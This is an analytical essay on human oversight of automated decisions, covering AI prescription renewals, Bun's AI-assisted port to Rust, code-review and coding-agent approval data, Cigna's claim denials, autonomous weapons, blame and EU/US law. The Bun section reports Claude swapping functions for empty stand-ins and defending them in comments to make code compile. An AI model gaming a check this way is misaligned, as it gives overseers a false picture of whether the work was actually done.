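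Giorgia Pozzi applies this work to medical software in *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023). Some American clinicians consult software that uses prescription records to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Pozzi argues that clinicians may trust such a score over what the patient tells them, even though neither can examine how the software produced it. In one widely reported case, a woman with severe pain was refused opioids, and nothing she said changed her risk score. The score seems to have been high because her dogs' prescriptions were recorded under her name, which she could easily have explained.

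Pozzi argues that such scores can wrong patients but doesn't measure how often they do. A renewal system could do the same, for example by treating a pharmacy record as more reliable than a patient who says she stopped taking a drug last month. Doctronic's plan guards against some of this by sending conflicting information to a physician. That helps only if the software detects the conflict and the physician gives the patient's account a fair hearing.

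AI could also let patients explain more than they can now. The Office has received anecdotal reports that Doctronic works in several languages, is available at night and takes a more thorough history in some cases. A patient who struggles to explain herself in English during a short appointment might find it much easier to describe her symptoms to a machine in Spanish. But giving more information gives her control only if it can change what happens next.

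For that, patients need to be able to see and correct what the process recorded about them. Doctronic promises to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review. But the agreement exempts its AI from a rule that telehealth providers must create medical records and make them available to patients. If the AI recorded "no dizziness" when a patient had written that she felt faint on the stairs, she might never find out. Showing her the summary before the order goes out would take little effort and could reveal errors that a physician reading the same summary could not notice.

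This would still give her control only over her own request. In Hille and colleagues' terms, patients in Utah can exercise a little control and help evaluate it through complaints, but they have hardly any part in enabling it. The Office invites public feedback and the board's meetings are open, but neither gives patients a vote on the drug list or on how many errors are acceptable before physicians stop checking first. The Office currently chooses how many prescriptions physicians must review before that happens, though people who take blood thinners might want more than 250 and people who live hours from the nearest physician might accept fewer.

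## What do the same tests show in other high-stakes work?

Programmers also have to decide when a person can stop checking every item. An AI can now write code faster than anyone can read it.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, so he is describing his employer's product.

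He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning.

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute without sleeping, and he doesn't claim to have read them all. He read the guides that the copies of Claude followed, monitored the workflows' output, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. He also compared "a lot of the code" with the original, but doesn't say how much.

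When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of the code. At one stage he asked for code that would compile, meaning the computer could turn it into a program. Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he says the problem stopped within hours.

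Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which are written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. On one Linux system, they made about 1.39 million checks. He merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. He doesn't say who wrote them, but they were in use before the port. He also reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, so Claude couldn't pass by choosing easier tests.

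The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary instruction was inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the feature broke for users but kept working in the developers' version. In another case, Claude left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit.

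These faults show how much Sumner's control depended on what the tests covered. They don't show the port was a mistake, since the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already runs on the new Bun. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the names of 563 Rust files.

### Twice as many changes and a flat revert rate

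Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year. Ten months later, pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their earlier level. That figure covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. It also includes the effects of company-wide developments that may have had nothing to do with AI, and the paper's main estimate of the gain from AI is lower, at 1.46 times.

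Reviewers couldn't keep up. Each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the company moved much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests that received | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. If AI had introduced many obvious faults, engineers would probably have reverted more of its work. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

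But a revert rate, like an override rate, can stay flat while both the number of faults and the share that people catch change. Suppose that 4% of changes were faulty and engineers reverted half of those, and that later 8% were faulty and they reverted a quarter. The revert rate would stay at 2%, but the faulty changes left in place would rise from 20 per 1,000 changes to 60. The company's total volume also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so under these assumptions about nine times as many faulty changes would remain. The merge rate is even less informative, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are.

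Human review became less common for this company's changes as a whole, but reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-assisted changes in particular. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments.

The evidence from software development is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these, pull requests from people with little ownership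 of the code got through faster than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI.

### Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and may ask permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan covers many later actions and gives the user something to evaluate, so people may be putting their effort where it has the most effect.

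Since most commands are harmless, the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic ran a better test by inserting a dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have had less reason to care. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to have an automated check approve or block most actions by default in its product. The check blocked 89% of the same commands.

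Experienced users of Claude Code often let it act without approving each action. The Decoder reports that new users did this in about 20% of sessions in an Anthropic study from February 2026. The share rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions, according to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki. Over the same range, the rate at which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. These users seem to be moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", as Baum and Laux define the terms. But the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they step in at the right moments.

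In software, who has control depends on the process. In the Bun port, most steps had no human controlling them, but Sumner controlled the process as a whole because he wrote its rules, saw the AI's behaviour change when he revised them, and decided when to merge. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers control a shrinking share of changes. Managers control which changes can bypass human review, though they can infer little from a flat revert rate about what they may be missing. In Claude Code, Anthropic sets the default rule for when the agent must ask for permission. Users can choose a different mode and administrators can fix one for a whole organisation, so they control that rule if they know about the setting and use it.

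### Denying claims in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Spending six minutes on each would have taken 30,000 hours, the full-time work of about 90 doctors for two months.

Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. Former employees said the system sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

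Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who became an executive at Cigna, created the list with his team. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, even though an internal presentation acknowledged that the denials would "create a negative customer experience".

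Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. According to Healthcare Dive, Cigna says PXDX doesn't use AI to review claims. That may well be true, since a simple list would be enough to find the mismatches. Either way, our question is what the doctors could see and change.

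Muney told ProPublica that reviewing a claim individually could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had previously paid such claims without looking at them, and he argued that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. These are good reasons not to have a doctor read every claim, but weaker reasons to have one sign a denial on medical grounds they haven't checked.

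One of the denials was for a $350 blood test ordered for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials that Cigna customers appealed were overturned, though that figure may not be specific to PXDX. If both numbers applied, 1,000 denials would lead to 50 appeals and 40 reversals. The 80% rate may not hold for the other 950 denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Those denials could include hundreds of mistakes or very few, and only an audit of a sample of them could show which.

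In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let patients continue part of their lawsuit against Cigna (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). According to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefits and broke California's law on unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge pointed to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Thomson Reuters reports that the claims for wrongful denial of benefits failed because the patients hadn't identified the specific plan terms that entitled them to payment.

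Cigna maintains that such lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of PXDX, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The early ruling decided only which claims could go forward, not whether the allegations are true.

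Reviewers can also lose control of a decision when they have plenty of time for it. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient should need. Internal documents from the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built it reportedly set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. With a target that tight, staff effectively have to follow the estimate, even if they are formally free to depart from it.

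If the former employees' accounts are accurate, Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim but didn't control the decision, because they never saw the information they needed to judge it. Cigna's executives controlled the whole process, because they chose the list, could estimate in advance the effect of changing it, and got the savings they wanted. Patients had some control over their own cases, but only if they appealed. The executives' control was probably stronger than the director's at the renewal clinic, so PXDX's problem wasn't a lack of human control.

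### Approving each target or setting limits in advance

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons after Article 36, a British campaign group, began using it in 2013. Once someone activates these weapons, they select and attack targets without further human action. Governments and their critics disagree about whether a person must approve each target or may set limits beforehand and let the weapon select targets within those limits.

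Asaro and other critics demand that a human decide on each attack. There are practical reasons for this, besides the objection in principle to letting machines kill. A person who looks at the target just before a strike might notice that a soldier is surrendering or that an ambulance has arrived. The laws of war also require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and critics doubt that a machine can make such judgements.

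Someone can approve every target without exercising much judgement. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants and that its analysts must examine each target independently.

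The United States argued in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if he approved the system's recommendations by reflex. Instead of human control, American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include decisions made before the weapon is launched. Critics of the policy reply that "appropriate" is vague enough to permit almost anything.

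The main alternative to having a person approve each shot is to limit in advance where a weapon can operate, for how long, and what type of target it can attack. For example, a commander might send a drone to search ten square kilometres for half an hour and attack only air-defence radars. This lets people make the decision while they still have time to study maps and intelligence. The weapon can also keep working if the enemy jams its radio link, and a defensive system can respond to missiles that arrive too fast for individual approval. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits of this kind in 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a requirement that humans supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time.

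But the situation can change after the commander sets the limits. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 5% during a half-hour mission and about 45% during a six-hour mission. The commander has approved the same area and type of target in both cases, but she knows much less about what the longer mission might hit. A weapon that detects radar signals also may not detect a hospital next to the radar.

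The two kinds of control can also fail together. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft over the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad. The crew could have held fire, but they had little time to discover that the classification was wrong.

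For weapons, an operator who approves each target controls the attack only if he has enough time and information to reject a bad target. A commander who sets narrow limits controls where, when and against what kind of object the weapon may be used. Within those limits, nobody controls which object it hits unless someone can watch and call off the attack. The commander has less control as the area gets wider and the mission gets longer.

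### Reversibility, time and visibility

| | Software | Health insurance | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo an error? | Usually, by restoring the earlier version, though they can't take back leaked data | The insurer can pay later, but the patient may have gone into debt or avoided further care | Nobody can undo a death |
| How much time is there to decide? | Hours or days for most changes | Days or weeks if the bill comes after treatment | Seconds for an incoming missile, often hours or days for a planned strike |
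| How soon does an error become visible? | At once if the program crashes, perhaps years later for a security flaw | The patient sees the denial quickly, but the insurer may learn of a mistake only on appeal | Sometimes at once, sometimes never if nobody investigates |

If people can easily undo an error, they can often rely on controlling the process as a whole, because they can repair a fault after it gets through and then change the rules. Sumner merged the port well before its official release, which gave his team time to find regressions. When errors can't be undone, it is better for a person to check each case before anything happens. If a person can't make that check, the process should handle only cases that carry very little risk.

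Control of each step works better when there is more time, because the reviewer can look for evidence that the AI missed. When time is very short, reviewers approve by reflex, and the rules set beforehand matter more. A planned strike on a building usually leaves time to set rules and to review each step. Missile defence leaves almost no time, even though a mistake can be fatal, so control has to come mostly from the rules. A ship's crew might switch on automatic fire only where they have confirmed there are no friendly aircraft, and turn it off when they can no longer confirm this.

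Errors that show up quickly also favour control of the whole process, because people can soon see which rule to change. Somebody has to look for hidden errors, perhaps by checking each case where a mistake would do serious harm and auditing a random sample of the rest. A wrong approval costs an insurer perhaps a few hundred dollars, but a wrong denial leaves a patient with the bill and usually stays hidden unless the patient appeals. An insurer could therefore let software approve claims automatically and have a doctor open the file before denying one on medical grounds. If that review would cost more than the medical test being claimed, the insurer could pay for the test, as Cigna used to.

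The factors can also lead to different conclusions within a single job. If a coding agent overwrites a scratch file, a programmer can see and reverse the change in a minute, but if it deletes a customer database that has no backup, the loss is permanent. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that run live services. Its own study suggests that a reviewer will do this badly if the dangerous command comes after 50 harmless ones, so a team might do better to have the agent ask only about commands that it can't undo.

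## Does responsibility follow control?

A programmer who approves a destructive command after 50 harmless ones has still approved it, and if it deletes a customer's database, her name will be in the log. Whether she deserves the blame depends partly on who decided that she should approve every command.

When the renewal clinic sends out a harmful order, being responsible for it can mean owing the patient an explanation, deserving blame, owing her money or having to repair the process. The physician who signed the order can usually explain what he saw and why he signed. That doesn't mean he should take all the blame or pay her, and he can't repair an escalation rule that he has no power to change.

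### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation, and the people who decided what the operator could see and do may escape attention.

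In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off backup pumps because they thought the system had too much water. Headlines blamed "human error", but the control room had no direct gauge for the water in one crucial tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. The plant's managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged.

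Rules can create a crumple zone in advance. Under US aviation law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. Elish points out that, under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed over control as designed. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people aboard died. By the certification standards, only the pilots had failed, even though Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

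The driver in the 2018 Uber crash fits the pattern too. Elish reports that Uber's software disabled the Volvo's own safety features whenever the car drove itself, and that the Volvo would probably have braked in time with them on. Yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was likely not at fault. Chiodo and colleagues recount that criminal liability fell on the driver. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down, but she hadn't chosen to disable the safety features.

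Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes, and that the pilots of Flight 447 had enough time and information to recover. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and her few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. The public doesn't always blame the operator, either. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, but by then nearly two years had passed since the first overdose, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. People may be especially likely to blame the operator when they judge quickly, because what the operator did is usually the first thing they learn.

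### Why the person who signs should answer

Professional bodies expect clinicians to answer for their own decisions. El Arab and colleagues cite the International Council of Nurses, which holds that nurses are personally accountable for ethical practice and must use their judgement when they accept or delegate responsibility.

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines can't be accountable to society in the same way. Software can't apologise or lose a licence, and a harmed patient needs a person who will explain what happened. If signing carried no responsibility, a physician would also have less reason to read before signing.

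Like the drunk driver who chose to drink, a physician who signs orders without reading them made an earlier choice, because he could have refused to work that way. How much he should answer for depends on what else he could have done. If he has the full chart and six minutes, he can fairly be held responsible for missing a dangerous dose. When the clinic gave him 36 seconds per request, 10 wrong renewals a week got past him, and trying harder would have prevented only some of them. He can be held responsible for not telling the director he needed more time, or for continuing to sign after she ignored him, but it would be unfair to blame him for each of the 10 as if he had had time to check it.

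Blame can also distort the physician's judgement. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review published by the French data protection authority's research lab, notes that people may see a personal risk in departing from an algorithm's decision if others hold the algorithm responsible for it. If the physician accepts a bad proposal, he can put part of the blame on the software. If he overrides a good one and the patient comes to harm, he bears the blame alone. He might also protect himself by holding every doubtful request, in which case some patients would run out of pills.

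### Dividing responsibility by what each party can change

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist had to oversee the AI, while endoscopists worried about liability. The paper argues against holding the endoscopist solely responsible, because she can't inspect the training data, modify updates or detect on her own that incoming cases have drifted from those the AI learned from.

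Baydili and colleagues would divide responsibility among three parties. Developers would answer for defining the system's purpose, documenting its limits and validating updates. Hospitals would answer for buying it, testing it locally, training staff, monitoring it and responding to incidents. Clinicians would answer for interpreting its output in light of the patient's condition. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor at the university, states the general principle that a person's responsibility must be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system.

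The renewal clinic's invented figures show how this might work. After the vendor's update, 12.8 wrong renewals go out in an average week.

| Wrong renewals a week | Why they went out | Who could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The physician missed the error in a flagged request | The physician |
| 4 | The AI wouldn't have flagged the request even before the update | The director, by having more requests reviewed |
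| 8 | The update stopped the AI from flagging the request | The vendor, or the director if she could have refused the update |

The physician would be responsible for 0.8 errors a week if he answered only for what he could change, but answering for everything that went wrong would include 12 errors a week in requests he never saw.

To find out which row a harmed patient belongs in, the clinic could run her request through the old version of the software, if the vendor has kept it, and see whether the AI would have flagged the request. The division is also less neat than the table suggests. The director signed a contract that let the vendor change the flags without her consent, so she may share responsibility for the last row. Sharing responsibility doesn't necessarily make either party less responsible.

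A well-known danger of sharing responsibility is that everyone blames someone else. The clinic could reduce this danger by promising to explain the error and compensate the patient first, and then recovering some of the money from the vendor. The patient would then get help without first having to work out whose fault the error was.

No one has good evidence on which arrangement works best. El Arab and colleagues found no tests of accountability or redress after AI-related errors, and no empirical comparisons of accountability arrangements. They covered only nursing and related work and excluded unpublished and non-English reports, so a hospital's internal review of an incident wouldn't have counted. Still, the gap is striking because the field so often insists on accountability. A useful study might compare hospitals with different arrangements, measuring how long harmed patients waited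 for an explanation and whether the same error happened again.

### Who feels responsible for a drone crash?

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how having a choice affects people's sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos in which it got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. It always left the correct action available in the first nine videos, but in the last video every action led to a crash.

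Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six, who felt about equally responsible. The number of options didn't affect how much responsibility participants assigned to the developer. Decisions were more accurate only in the group with one option, so the AI's restrictions improved safety only when participants could do nothing but accept or reject a single action. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

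Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains, but they warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices. The final crash is a reason to take that warning seriously, because participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one, even though nobody could have prevented the crash by choosing a different action. Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes they had caused, since they answered the questionnaire only at the end. But if extra options make people feel responsible for harm they can't prevent, their feelings are a poor guide to how much control they had.

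The participants were novices, and nothing real was at stake. They rated their own responsibility, so the experiment doesn't show whom other people would blame. Abbink describes driving simulations in which people said the driver was responsible even though they knew this was unreasonable. If both findings hold more widely, an overseer with one button may feel less responsible while other people still blame her.

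### Article 14: can somebody step in?

Three legal tests deal with human involvement, and each protects people from a different failure. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

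These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which can include medical devices.

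Article 14 is mostly about control of a step. Its list closely resembles access plus an effective power to intervene. The power to stop the system is broader because it affects every case. But the article doesn't require anyone to read each case, and it doesn't say who should write the escalation rule. If staff could monitor the AI, override it and switch it off, a European version of the clinic might satisfy Article 14 even though nobody read 900 of its 1,000 requests. Other parts of the Act, including its requirements for risk management and for monitoring after a product goes on sale, deal more directly with the whole process.

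### Article 22: did a machine decide?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data, so a European clinic whose AI refused renewals by itself would probably need the patient's explicit consent or a specific law.

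The test is about a single decision, and a company might try to pass it by having an employee click "confirm". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision.

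The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), an online forum on constitutional law, this rested on a finding that, in practice, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, the applicant would have rights against a bank that might not know how the agency had calculated her score. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the agency, too, must now comply with Article 22.

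This ruling comes closer than the text of Article 22 to addressing who controls the whole process. It is based on what lenders do across many cases and places a duty on the organisation that sets the scores. But its factual test has the same weakness as an override rate. A bank that carefully reads every file might still refuse nearly everyone with a low score because the scores are accurate. This is a problem for judging whether the bank's staff control their decisions, but it matters less to the applicant, who needs an explanation from SCHUFA either way.

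The EDPS similarly advises that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. It adds that including a human shouldn't serve to deflect accountability.

### The FDA: can the clinician check the reasons?

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation of that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. The last is that its maker intends it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when treating a patient. If software fails any of the criteria,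 the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

This test covers whether a person has access to a step, and it depends on what the maker intends. A separate National Law Review article reports that the FDA will now also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. But a clinic can still defeat the test's purpose by cutting the physician's time from six minutes to 36 seconds. The software would display the same reasons, but he would no longer have time to review them.

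The FDA has also relaxed its approach to software that offers only one recommendation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency won't enforce its device rules against such software if a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. That may be sensible where there is only one good option, but it makes it more important that physicians can tell when the recommendation is wrong, which clinicians often fail to do.

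Baydili and colleagues describe how a device maker can file a plan that specifies future changes and how it will validate them. Software that qualifies for the exclusion isn't subject to device rules. So because a clinician can check each recommendation, the FDA may have no authority over an update that alters all of them. The renewal clinic couldn't use the exclusion for its 900 unread requests, since the AI isn't advising a professional on those.

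### Does explaining a process make blame harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the GDPR and the AI Act should push developers towards involved interaction, in which the machine asks a person several questions that can change the result. They also claim that this creates an unavoidable trade-off, in which an arrangement that makes a process easier to explain makes responsibility harder to assign.

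Each question the machine asks reveals something about what it is doing, so a series of questions makes the process easier to explain. But each answer affects what the machine does next, and its next question affects what the person says. After a long exchange, it is hard to tell which human or machine decision most influenced the result. If a person only accepts or rejects a finished proposal, their contribution is obvious, though perhaps nobody knows how the machine arrived at the proposal.

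If the clinic's software offers the physician three options and the one he picks harms the patient, we can easily say what would have happened if he had chosen differently, because the software carries out whatever he picks. On the screen that asks a series of questions, he says that the patient's dizziness matters, decides to change the drug and picks a replacement, which harms her. If he had said that the dizziness didn't matter, the software would have asked other questions, and nobody knows how he would have answered them. Six yes-or-no questions could produce 64 routes through the conversation, and the log records only one. Chiodo and colleagues are right that we may not be able to tell from a complete log how much each answer mattered.

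Although that makes influence hard to measure, someone reviewing the log can still judge fault by asking whether each answer was reasonable given what the physician knew at the time. If he dismissed the dizziness although the screen showed very low blood pressure, he made a mistake, regardless of where the other 63 routes would have led. If the software never asked about the patient's kidneys, its designers may have made a mistake. The log from a screen with only "send" and "stop" would contain a single click and much less evidence about either mistake. Making a process more explainable can therefore help reviewers assign fault, even though it makes influence harder to measure.

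The trade-off can also be avoided, because software can show the basis for a proposal without requiring input from the physician. The clinic could display the date and result of the last kidney test next to each proposal. The physician would understand the proposal better but would still make only one choice, at the end.

A simple arrangement also doesn't guarantee that the right person takes responsibility. In the Uber crash, the driver's failure was much easier to see than the effect of the company's decisions about braking, warnings and staffing. Clear evidence of one person's contribution can help turn that person into a crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues oppose making the human answer for the whole failure under any of the arrangements they describe, unless the person was malicious or seriously negligent.

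For cases where nobody can determine what caused the harm, they suggest learning from British asbestos litigation. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A court could similarly divide the cost of a harmful renewal without deciding which answer or update caused it.

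The comparison is helpful, but exposure to asbestos is easier to add up than a physician's six answers and a vendor's update. A court might instead divide the cost according to each party's contribution to the risk, if the clinic had figures like those in the table above. Dividing the cost can also leave the injured person without full compensation. Workers lost the share owed by any employer that had gone bankrupt. Within months, Parliament changed the law so that mesothelioma victims could claim the full amount from any responsible employer. A patient would need similar protection if the vendor that changed the flags had gone out of business.
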